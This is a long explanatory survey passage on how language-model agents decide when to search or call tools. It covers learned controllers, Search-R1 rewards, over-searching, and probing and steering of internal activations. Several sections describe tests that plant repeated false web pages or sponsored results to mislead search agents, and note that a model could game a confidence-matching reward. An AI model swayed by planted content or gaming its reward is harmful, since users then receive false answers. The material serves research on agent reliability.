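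Emunds and colleagues measured readability by counting the conditions in the rules. The pure rules for Seaquest contain 4, while an earlier system with rules for individual movements needed 46. This count leaves out the neural networks that carry out the skills, and nobody tested whether people could predict the agent's choices. A reasoning controller would have a similar gap, since a rule might explain why the controller chose to retrieve but not the search query the reasoner wrote.

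### Thirty weights that keep changing

In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues trained a controller that is small enough to print in full. It decides how an agent should use its experience of earlier tasks. The agent can answer directly, read records of similar cases, read general guidance, or write new guidance from past cases and then use it. Like the decision whether to search documents, this choice depends on whether extra material will help.

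The controller's input, *x*, is a list of nine numbers. Two measure how similar the stored cases and guidance are to the current task, four measure their quality, two describe the mix of successes and failures among the cases, and the last is always 1. Each action *a* has its own list of weights, θₐ, and its predicted reward is the weighted sum *x* · θₐ. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward *r*, the controller updates that action's weights:

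*A* ← γ*A* + *xx*ᵀ

*b* ← γ*b* + *rx*

θ = *A*⁻¹*b*

This is ordinary linear regression, except that results count less as they get older. With γ set to 0.98, a result from 50 tasks ago counts about 36% as much as the latest one.

The controller chooses actions by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random set of weights for each action from a bell curve centred on θ, then takes the action with the highest score under those weights. The curve is wide for actions with little evidence, so the controller sometimes tries them even when another action has a higher prediction. If it hasn't taken an action for a long time, forgetting widens that action's curve again.

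Two of the inputs count for only one of the actions, which leaves 30 usable weights. Even so, the weights alone can't explain a particular choice. Suppose the controller predicts a reward of 0.65 for reading past cases and 0.60 for answering directly, but the random draws score them 0.58 and 0.63. It answers directly because it is exploring. To explain that choice, a log would have to record both the draws and the weights at that moment.

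Even without the randomness, the weights would be hard to interpret. The inputs include similarity, quality and a combination of the two, so a weight on one of them means little without the others. The controller rescales each input against its running average, so the same similarity score can produce a different input later. The quality of a past case is easy to understand (1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial or unknown result and 0 for a failure). Similarity comes from comparing embeddings, so a large weight on it would show that the controller relies on similarity, but not which similarities matter. Zhao and colleagues don't report the learned weights.

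Across 16 combinations of benchmark and language model, the Thompson-sampling controller had a higher first-attempt success rate than a hand-written rule in 11, and its average lead was 1.2 percentage points. The rule uses fixed thresholds on the two similarity scores. Each combination was run only once, so the simpler rule may perform almost as well.

Stopping the learning halfway through each series of tasks had a larger effect. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, it lowered first-attempt success by 0.6 to 5.5 points on the four benchmarks, though one of these runs used a different exploration method. Frozen weights are much easier to study, and this drop is a rough estimate of the performance lost by freezing them.

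### How much does a simpler model lose?

None of these designs chooses retrieval actions for multi-hop questions. In *The Fellowship of the Query*, Al-Maamari, Zerhoudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this by choosing among seven actions: decompose, search, reformulate, extract, synthesize, verify and finish. They also compared an opaque controller with a simpler one on the same decisions.

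The small models learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A much larger model attempted 5,000 questions, and 1,490 of its attempts passed checks, including one for a correct answer. The small models learned to predict the larger model's next action from the question, the earlier steps and the evidence so far. Such a controller has no reward formula to help explain its behavior. If it searches too often, it may have copied this from the larger model.

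The simpler model was logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on rarer words. It scores each action by adding up contributions from the words in the text, so an investigator can list the words that contribute most to "search" or "finish". The table shows how well each model predicted 1,646 new actions.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, trained | 75.8% | 0.65 |
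| Logistic regression on word counts | 71.0% | 0.54 |
| Granite 4.0 350M, trained | 65.9% | 0.57 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, untrained | 44.0% | 0.17 |

F1 is a single score for how often a model is right when it predicts an action and what share of that action's real occurrences it finds. *Macro-F1* is the average over the seven actions, so rare actions count as much as common ones. "Verify" was the right action only 17 times (1% of the test), but it counts for a seventh of the score. This helps to explain why the readable model loses 0.11 in macro-F1 but only 4.8 points in accuracy, or about 79 of 1,646 actions. The readable model was also more accurate than the smallest of the opaque language models.

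We can't tell whether those 79 actions matter, because the teacher's action isn't always the only good one. Al-Maamari and colleagues tested full question answering only with language models as controllers. When they replaced the untrained controller with the trained one and kept the same model for writing answers, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 75.3% to 76.6%, which could easily be chance. If such a large improvement in predicting actions barely changed the answers, the smaller gap between logistic regression and the trained model might not change them much either. Testing this would require running logistic regression as the controller.

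The comparison also doesn't show how well the best readable model could do. Word counts are crude features, and a short list of well-chosen facts about the search so far might predict the actions better. But a person can't simulate logistic regression with thousands of word weights by hand, and a model simple enough to simulate might predict the actions less well.

### What does "retrieve if confidence is low" mean?

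The main objection to applying Rudin's argument to controllers is that the difficulty of interpretation moves to the component that turns text into states. For example, the rule "retrieve if confidence is below 0.7" can't be fully understood without knowing how the system calculates confidence.

Suppose the reasoner is asked where Rembrandt died and gives the word "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.5. If confidence is the probability of that word, the system retrieves. ProbTree instead averages the log-probabilities of a whole explanation. If the explanation has nine other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average is −0.078, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92, so the system answers from memory. The probability of "Amsterdam" is still 0.5, but averaging it with the predictable words around it raises the confidence score. Asking the reasoner to state its confidence as a percentage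 could give yet another number.

The same thing can happen with rules about plain facts. GPT-4o's first draft for Seaquest counted the submarine's oxygen as low when it fell below 20. Emunds and colleagues changed this to 10, which altered the policy without changing the wording of the rule "surface if oxygen is low". The draft also calculated the number of divers collected as six minus the number with a valid position, so an empty submarine would count as having collected all six if no divers were in view. Someone who read only the rule "surface if all divers are collected" couldn't have spotted this.

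A controller that Vatsa and Eiers built for failed software tests at Mozilla shows how much a poor estimate can cost. The controller estimates the probability *p* that a failure comes from a real fault in new code. Ignoring a real fault costs two hours of a developer's time, undoing a good change costs one hour, and asking a person costs a quarter of an hour. Once further testing isn't worthwhile, the cheapest policy follows from arithmetic:

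- Ignore the failure if *p* is below 0.125, because 2*p* is then less than 0.25.
- Undo the change if *p* is above 0.75, because 1 − *p* is then less than 0.25.
- Otherwise, ask a person.

The thresholds are correct, but the probabilities weren't. In the highest range of estimates, where the controller undid changes, the fault was real in only 51 of 71 cases, or 72%. When Vatsa and Eiers recalibrated how much each piece of evidence counted, the average cost fell from $16.18 to $14.16 per failure, with the same thresholds. (The simple rule "rerun the test once, then ask a person" cost $13.23, a difference small enough to be chance.)

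Some of that evidence came from a language model that read the error messages, so the state depended partly on an opaque model. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the messages correctly 80.0% of the time and Qwen 73.4%, compared with 62.0% for always answering "not a real fault". The SymPy controller had a similar problem because one of the facts it used was whether the coding agent's own test passed, and in pilot runs a pass was misleading in 15 of 45 cases.

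The objection doesn't defeat Rudin's argument, because a mistaken fact is often easier to find than a mistaken policy. People can label a sample of conversations and compare the rules' readings with those labels. In the telecom work, the rules identified the kind of problem in 1,717 of 1,721 conversations and correctly recorded whether it was fixed on 95.7% of turns. Most of the errors about fixes recorded a failed fix as a success, which could end a conversation too early. The remaining failures came mostly from errors in reading the conversation and carrying out steps. Vatsa and Eiers fixed the most common failure in each new version, and failures fell from 20 to 12 to 5 per 114 cases on successive test sets.

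These checks took more work than the 14-line table of actions suggests. A coding agent wrote between 300 and 1,250 lines of Python for each job, including the rules for reading the text. The telecom state also needed only a few facts, and customers reported most of them fairly directly. It is much harder to label whether two documents really disagree, or whether a reasoner knows where Rembrandt died.

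An investigator could test how much a retrieval rule depends on the way "confidence" is calculated. They could keep the threshold at 0.7, calculate confidence in several ways for the same thousand questions, and count the questions on which the action changes. If it changed on 300 of them, a person who knew only the written rule couldn't reliably predict what the controller would do.

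## What rule does a model learn when it is trained to decide for itself when to search?

In many search systems, the model that does the reasoning also decides when to search, and reinforcement learning trains it to reason, search and answer together. These systems have no explicit rule, such as "retrieve if confidence is below 0.7", that researchers could use as a starting point. Researchers have mostly tried to infer the search rule from the model's behavior.

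### How Search-R1 works

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, introduced a training method that later studies often use as a baseline. Each attempt at a question goes like this:

1. The model receives the question and instructions to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer when it needs nothing more.
2. It writes some reasoning, followed by either a search query or an answer, which it places between special markers.
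3. If it writes a query, the software fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model then returns to step 2.
4. If it writes neither, the software adds a sentence telling it to rethink.
5. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
6. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

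Search-R1's training adjusts the probabilities only of the words the model wrote, not of the passages it retrieved. When Jin and colleagues removed this restriction, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. A system that retrieved passages once for every question scored 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 27.6%. Search-R1 therefore learned something useful about searching. Its output became shorter for the first 100 training steps and then longer, as it began to search more often.

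### Why doesn't the reward show which searches were needed?

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the Rembrandt question. In two, it answers "Leiden" from memory. In the other three, it correctly answers "Amsterdam" after one, two and four searches. The average reward is 0.6, so a training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average gives each right attempt a score of +0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. All four searches in the longest attempt get +0.4, even if the last three found nothing new.

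Search-R1's default training method assigns credit a little more precisely, because a second network estimates the expected reward at each point in the text. But that network also learns only from final answers, so nothing discourages an extra search that leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged. In metareasoning terms, computation carries no penalty, so any search that might help at all is worth making.

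The reward also treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" identically. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, worked out what happens if a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. With probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected reward of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), so it is better than declining when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

The model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when λ = 1, but it should always guess when λ = 0, as in Search-R1. Yang and colleagues trained a model with the Search-R1 method and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The prompt allowed the model to decline, but the share of questions it declined fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps, depending on the run.

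### How often do models search too much or too little?

*Over-searching* means searching when it isn't needed, and *under-searching* means answering or continuing without a search that was needed. Researchers use different measures of whether a search was needed.

*Search Wisely* (2025) checks individual steps against the correct answers. To measure over-searching, it had the model answer each of its own search queries using only its memory and the earlier text. Search-R1 could do this for 27.7% of its searches, and a similar system called R1-Searcher for 20.2%. To measure under-searching, the paper counted errors in steps without a search, and found them in 34.0% of these steps for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. These error rates probably overstate under-searching, because a search wouldn't fix a mistake in arithmetic or logic. The over-searching figures rely on hindsight, since a model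 that remembers the right answer may still have good reason to check it.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, instead compare the action with the model's own opinion. At each decision, they separately ask the model whether it can answer confidently, and calculate

*b* = *P*(yes) − *P*(no)

Searching when *b* is positive counts as over-searching, and answering when *b* is negative counts as under-searching. If a model is wrongly sure that Rembrandt died in Leiden and answers without searching, it has under-searched by the measure in *Search Wisely*, but not by the measure based on *b*.

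A third approach is to study whole sets of questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search when more searches use more resources but no longer improve the results. They tested nine general-purpose models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With a search engine available, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The average number of tokens per correct response, including an amount added for each search, doubled from 382 to 765.

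The number of searches alone is a poor measure of how good a search rule is. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate model, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures in long searches to evidence that the agent never found. In the rest, the agent's main error was in how it used the evidence it had, so a better rule for when to search wouldn't have fixed most of these failures.

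### How rewards and search engines change the rule

The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for 7-billion-parameter models trained in four ways. The search counts are averages over three collections of simple questions and four of multi-hop questions.

| Method | What it adds to the final-answer reward | Searches, simple | Searches, multi-hop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Nothing | 1.75 | 3.26 | 39.6% |
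| HiPRAG | A language model's verdict on over- and under-searching | 1.82 | 2.43 | 42.9% |
| GiGPO | Separate credit for each step | 0.94 | 1.48 | 43.9% |
| MetaRAG | A bonus when the action matches the model's opinion | 1.55 | 1.88 | 45.4% |

All four models searched more on multi-hop questions, so even Search-R1's number of searches depends on something about the question. Search-R1 made the most searches overall and had the lowest accuracy.

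MetaRAG's bonus applies only to attempts with a right answer, and raises their reward by at most 10%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues varied how it worked. When the bonus used only the over-searching diagnosis, the model averaged 1.33 searches, compared with 2.56 when it used only the under-searching diagnosis. Accuracy was 41.3% and 42.4%. A small change in the reward can therefore nearly double the amount of searching while barely changing the number of right answers. (The full method averaged 1.60 searches and 41.7%. Without the bonus, the figures were 2.14 and 41.9%, so its benefit here was fewer searches, not more right answers.)

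The same weights produce both the opinion and the action, so training might make them agree by changing the opinion. A model that learned to say "yes" just before answering would look well calibrated by this measure. Comparing the opinions with actual success before and after training would show whether this had happened.

Rewarding a model for retrieving useful documents didn't work well for Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They gave a small reward to wrong answers if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 points in the other.

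The search engine had a much larger effect. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with several engines:

- With random passages, it soon learned to avoid searching, and scored 24.1%.
- With BM25, which matches keywords, it gradually searched more, apparently to make up for poor results, and scored 35.2%.
- With E5, which compares embeddings, it settled on a moderate number of searches and scored 43.0%.

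The reward formula was the same each time. For controllers like MetaCtrl, the formula predicted fairly well how strongly a policy would intervene, but here it doesn't even predict whether the model will search.

Training can also eliminate searching when the search engine works. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system with a separate searching component that learned only from outcomes. The share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 of training to 100% at step 400, while accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The share of runs that produced an answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3% over the same period, so accuracy among those runs must have fallen from about 52% to 22%. Training may have favoured finishing over searching, though the figures don't prove it.

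### Testing the rule without opening the model

Because counts can't identify a rule, researchers have also changed one thing at a time to see how the model responds.

Yang and colleagues took 1,114 multi-hop questions and, for each one, added eight short pages to the document collection, all making the same unsupported claim in different words. The claim was true in one version of the pages and false in the other, and the wording was identical apart from the answer. The original passage that settled the question remained in the collection.

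Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question with the original collection, and 1.89 and 1.91 with the two kinds of added page, so it stopped early to about the same extent whether the claim was true or false. Yang and colleagues conclude that it stops once a passage states an answer, which is a rule that a person can read and apply. The rule makes Search-R1 vulnerable to false pages. Eight false pages changed 66% of the answers it had previously got right, and one changed 48%.

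The model might instead be stopping because the passages agree. That rule would also fit the search counts, since all three passages from a search may agree when the collection holds eight copies. To test this, an investigator could add eight pages that each name a different city. A model that stops at any stated answer would still stop early, while one that looks for agreement would continue.

Early stopping does not seem to be the whole problem. When Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 continue for at least three turns, it averaged 3.18 searches, but the false pages still changed 55.5% of its right answers. More searching evidently helps only if the queries find new information. In other agents they tested, the false claim replaced 25% to 34% of right answers when the agent had found the original passage, and 70% to 85% when it hadn't. Those figures are weaker evidence than the direct interventions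 because they come from sorting attempts afterwards, and the passage may be easier to find on easier questions.

Deleting the original passage tests whether a model declines to answer when evidence is missing. Every model declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the passage was gone. Yang and colleagues then trained a model on altered collections, with a small penalty for wrong answers. After this training, eight false pages changed only 28.9% of its right answers, but it still declined only 37.6% of questions with the passage deleted, compared with 27.8% with it intact. Training improved its handling of repeated claims much more than its response to missing evidence.

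Xie and colleagues varied the quality of the whole document collection without retraining the models. When they replaced an up-to-date Wikipedia with noisy web pages, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They attribute the higher cost to extra searching, though their measure also counts the length of the retrieved text. Models that have already been trained therefore seem to search more when the documents are bad, whereas Jin and colleagues' model learned to give up searching when it was trained with bad documents. So testing one trained policy with different search engines can't show what training with those engines would produce.

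Other features to vary include:

- **The evidence available.** *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) measures how uncertain a model would be without the evidence, then compares this with how often it searches. HiPRAG and the new method both searched often when uncertainty was high, but HiPRAG searched more when it was low.
- **The order of evidence.** In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), the evidence that came first affected the final answer more when models had to search than when they received everything at once. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as the need to spend tool calls.
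- **The position of one result.** *CAVEAT* (2026) moves a single inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of a shop's results. In a harder version of the shopping task, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 times, and each time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages.
- **The earlier conversation.** Xie and colleagues kept the last question fixed and changed the ones before it. After a series of answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable one.

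An investigator could also change the Rembrandt question itself, for example by replacing the painter with an obscure one or by supplying the painter's name. Any rule proposed from such tests should also predict how often the model searches on new questions. The tests can't show how the model represents a feature, and they can miss features that nobody thought to vary.

Grouping questions by their outcome is less reliable. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes a training method meant to shorten searches only when the evidence is sufficient. On questions that only KnowGPO solved, it took 9.83 turns on average, compared with 11.55 for ordinary training. On questions that neither method solved, it took 10.85. This fits the intended rule, but any policy may finish sooner on questions it finds easy. A better test would be to add the decisive passage at a chosen turn and check whether the agent then stops.

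### Does it help to name the steps?

*MetaAct-RL* (Xi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason about mathematics using three kinds of step. *Forward reasoning* continues the solution, *critique* looks for mistakes, and *refinement* corrects them. The model chooses and writes each step itself, unlike in PG-HAP, where a planner chooses among nine named actions. It learns first from 24,307 worked examples that mix the three kinds of step, then through reinforcement learning.

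When Xi and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model drifted towards plain reasoning, so they made two changes. First, they made the reward depend on length. A right answer gets 1 + *r* and a wrong one gets −0.5*r*, where *r* is the solution's length divided by the average length for that question, limited to between 0.5 and 1.5. Second, they started about half of the attempts immediately after a mistake in an existing solution, where critique is likely to be useful.

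| Training | Forward reasoning | Critique | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 65.4% | 31.9% | 2.7% |
| With reward for right answers | 73.4% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| With both changes | 54.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

The full method averaged 42.2% on six mathematics tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.2% for reinforcement learning without the extra kinds of step. Removing either change lowered accuracy.

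The categories show that ordinary training was making critique less common, which the accuracy figures alone would have hidden. They don't show that the model critiques when it has detected a mistake. A right answer receives a reward of 2.5 at 1.5 times the usual length but only 1.5 at half the usual length, so a model could also add critiques because they make the solution longer. Xi and colleagues already collect states that follow a mistake. Comparing how often the model chooses critique in those states with the mistake left in and with it corrected would separate these explanations.

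The categories also depend on interpretation. In the published example, the steps form one continuous text, in which a critique begins "Wait, let's check this calculation". Someone therefore has to decide where each step begins and which kind it is. Xi and colleagues found steps outside the three categories, such as splitting a problem into cases.

### Taking the decision out of the text

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the choice of a tool from the words around it in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*. A language model normally gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researchers added options that aren't words, including one that opens a calculator. Once the calculator is open, the model can choose only its buttons, and pressing "=" returns it to ordinary text.

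This gives an explicit probability that the model will open the calculator at each position in its reasoning. An investigator can see exactly when the model used the calculator and how likely it was to use it at other points, without guessing whether the word "calculate" was an action or part of a sentence. The investigator still can't tell from the probability what in the text raised or lowered it.

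Their training method also supplies some of the information missing from Search-R1's reward. It takes an ordinary attempt, picks a point where the word "calculate" would have been likely, forces the model to open the calculator there and lets it finish. If every ordinary attempt at a problem has failed, the model learns from the difference between the two rewards, so if the original earned 0 and the forced version earned 1, the forced version gets a score of +1. This difference is a direct estimate of how much the action helped, but a noisy one because the text after the action can differ too. The method doesn't test the reverse by removing a calculation to see whether the model needed it.

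On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 84.3% of problems, compared with 66.7% for the best method that called the calculator through ordinary text.

Yue and colleagues recovered a complete decision rule for another task, sorting four hidden numbers by comparing and swapping them. When the model always took its most probable action, a fixed decision tree described its behaviour exactly. They removed some redundant comparisons from the tree and wrote the result as a 15-line algorithm. The model averaged 5.71 comparisons, the edited algorithm averages 4.83, and the lowest possible average is 4.67. The 15-line algorithm is therefore an improvement on the model's policy rather than an exact description of it.

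The full tree could be drawn because four different numbers have only 24 possible orders and each comparison has a simple result. Search-R1 reads three passages at a time from a collection of 21 million, so nobody could draw its tree the same way.

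## Where inside a model is the decision to call a tool made?

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone how a model represents its search rule, so they have also studied models' internals. Most of this work uses general-purpose models that can call a search engine, a calculator or another program. Like Search-R1, these models decide when to make a call themselves, without a separate controller. Many of them open a tool call with a special marker, so the decision is whether to output that marker as the next token.

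### Reading, swapping and pushing activations

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to predict the next token. We write *h* for the list at a given layer and token.

A *linear probe* tries to read one fact from *h*. An investigator collects *h* from many prompts and labels each prompt, for example with 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it didn't. Training then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that best fit

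*P*(label is 1) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new prompts, *h* contains the information in an easily readable form, but the rest of the model may not use it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could often recover a word's broader category from the activations, but changing the activations along the same directions had only a weak effect on the model's predictions. A failed probe is inconclusive too. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) points out that the information may be at another position or in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

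*Activation patching* tests whether activations affect a model's output by overwriting them during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Suppose a model answers one prompt directly and calls a tool on another. If copying *h* from the second run into the first produces a tool call, then *h* carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the decision. That conclusion applies to the prompts tested. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) warns that results vary with the choice of contrasting prompts, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that they also vary with the measure of success and the way the investigator alters the prompt. After the final layer, copying *h* at the last token always reproduces the other run's prediction, because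 the model uses nothing else to make it. A patch that works in an earlier layer is therefore better evidence of where the decision forms.

*Activation steering* adds a vector to *h*. The usual choice is a difference of means:

*v* = (average *h* on prompts with a call) − (average *h* on prompts without one)

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

If *h* had only two numbers, and they averaged (5, 2) when the model calls a tool and (1, 2) when it doesn't, *v* would be (4, 0). Steering would then change only the first number. A negative strength α pushes the model towards answering directly. If steering changes the action, the direction *v* can control the decision. But a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, so investigators compare the effect of *v* with that of random vectors of the same length. Even when steering clearly works, it doesn't show what in a prompt normally moves *h* along *v*.

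### One verb flips the decision

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, applied all three methods to Qwen3-8B. They first needed a small change that reliably altered the decision, because agent prompts contain hundreds of tokens of instructions. In their coding tasks, the model had a tool for writing files. When a user asked it to "save" a described function in a file, its first token was the marker that opens a tool call. When they changed only "save" to "explore", the model began an ordinary written answer.

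They collected 500 such pairs. The verbs that led to calls were *add*, *build*, *complete*, *save* and *write*, and those that led to written answers were *discuss*, *explore*, *inspect*, *review* and *study*. They estimated the vector from 300 pairs and tested it on the other 200.

Patching showed that the verb's influence moved from the verb itself in the early layers to the last token of the prompt in later layers. Copying the activations at that last token at layer 24 of 36 produced a call on 100% of the test prompts that had led to written answers.

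Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference in layer 24 activations between the two prompts in each pair, which gives the same result as the difference of means. Adding this *tool-call vector* raised the marker's average score from 25.1 to 32.5, slightly above its normal 32.3 on prompts that lead to calls. The table shows how often the vector changed Qwen3-8B's decision in each test.

| Test | Adding it produced a call | Subtracting it stopped a call | Random vector (add, subtract) |
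|---|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% | 18.7%, 2.3% |
| Web search, databases and email | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Long customer-service conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% | 0.0%, 1.5% |
| Requests without an instruction | not tested | 93.1% | not tested, 16.2% at 1.5 times the strength |

The conversations are the most demanding test. They come from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Vatsa and Eiers used, and contain 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. A vector derived from one-word changes to coding requests still had a large effect there, far beyond that of a random vector. But nearly two thirds of the calls survived its removal. The model may have other reasons for calling in these conversations, or it may simply be further from the point where its decision changes. (In the tests on web search, databases and email, Gong and colleagues rescaled the vector using other prompts from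 the same domain, so those perfect scores used some information about the new setting.)

They repeated the work on six other models. In the customer-service conversations, subtracting each model's vector stopped 61.3% to 97.0% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 7.5% to 92.0% of the turns without one. Random vectors sometimes stopped calls too. On requests without an instruction, applying a random vector at 1.5 times the usual strength stopped 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls. The real vector stopped all of them, so most of that effect was not specific to the real vector.

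In Qwen3-8B, the decision seems to form over several layers. Adding a vector fitted at layer 22 produced calls on 82.0% of prompts, but subtracting it left 45.7% of calls in place. At layer 23, the figures were 100% and 12.0%, and at layer 24 the vector gave complete control. In the two Qwen3.5 models, Gong and colleagues intervened just before the last of 32 layers, where the activations at the last token contain nearly everything that determines the next token, so their success there is little evidence of where the decision forms.

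The computation is also spread out. One search found a core of 18 components whose outputs could reproduce the tool call when copied into the other prompt, but random sets of 18 components recovered almost 98% of the effect. The layer-24 activations are a compact place to intervene, but no small set of components seems to be solely responsible for them.

### The prompt makes calling the default

Gong and colleagues found that the difference between "save" and "explore" comes mostly from "explore" suppressing the tool call. With neutral verbs such as *handle* and *process*, the average probability of a call was already 0.85. They removed parts of the prompt to see where this tendency to call the tool came from.

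| Prompt | Probability of a call, neutral verb | Probability of a call, analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool's description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Without the format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The model calls a tool by default because of the format template, which shows it how to write a tool call. With the template alone, the model opened a call almost every time, even though the prompt described no tool. The tool's description makes the model more sensitive to the verb. The default also depends on the message containing a task, since greetings and empty messages didn't lead to calls.

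Gong and colleagues studied how analysis verbs suppress the default by looking at layers 20 to 23, where the difference along the vector grows quickly. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, contribute 78% of the difference. They analysed these blocks with *transcoders*, which approximate a block's output as a sum of many simpler *features*, each active on certain prompts. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on the other prompts. One of the former responded most strongly to "discuss" and "explore", and its output pointed towards words such as *none* and *neither*.

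Switching off five of the 655,360 features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features gave a rate of 2.5%. This supports the suppression account, because the wording of the requests stayed the same. But the five features closed only 8.8% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, so most of the mechanism remains unexplained.

A further test linked these layers to the vector. When Gong and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs on analysis prompts with those from their paired prompts, 95.0% of the analysis prompts led to tool calls. When they then restored only the original position along the vector, the call rate fell to zero.

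A verb's effect depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the tool wrote files, and on 100% when it submitted reviews. "Call the tool if it does what the user asks" is therefore a better rule than "don't call a tool if the user says *review*", which fits the coding requests but fails when the tool changes. The better rule still isn't exact, because "write" led to a call on 34% of requests when the only tool submitted reviews.

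The study's main limit is that Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, so the 100% success rates describe prompts where one word was already enough. They also ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off, which forced it to decide in its first token. A model that writes out its reasoning first may decide before or during that text, which researchers study with other probes. The study also didn't test whether the model, after opening a call, chose the right tool, gave it valid inputs or completed the task.

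Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar vector without matched pairs in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They ranked a few thousand ordinary questions by how likely the model was to open a tool call, then subtracted the average activations for the lowest-ranked questions from those for the highest-ranked. At a steering strength of α = −2, the call rate was 0% in all five models. At α = 2, it was 100% in four of them and 82% in the other. Steering too strongly made some models produce malformed calls or invent tool names.

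On questions about obscure subjects, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29% with no searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Chen and colleagues report that the extra searches were mainly for subjects the model didn't know. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of this because they cover only the most obscure tenth of the questions, where almost any increase in searching should help.

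### Does a model know when it needs a tool?

A model can have a clear internal signal for calling a tool and still call it at the wrong times. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared when four models used a tool with when they needed one. They had each model attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted the tool as necessary unless all ten answers were correct. They then offered the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, or a search engine for 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, and recorded whether it used the tool.

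The table shows the arithmetic results. A mismatch is either a call that the model didn't need or a missing call that it did.

| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |

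Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator too often, while the other models mostly called it too rarely. Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to call it on problems it needed help with than on the rest. On TruthfulQA, the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%.

Some of these mismatches may be sensible choices, because the definition is strict. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Under the metareasoning standard, a call that raises the model's chance of success from 95% to 100% is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05.

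Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the probe for necessity was weaker on TruthfulQA. They also measured the cosine between the two probes' weights, which is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In some models the directions partly agreed in the middle layers, but in the late layers at the last token, they were nearly at right angles. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosines at the last layer were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

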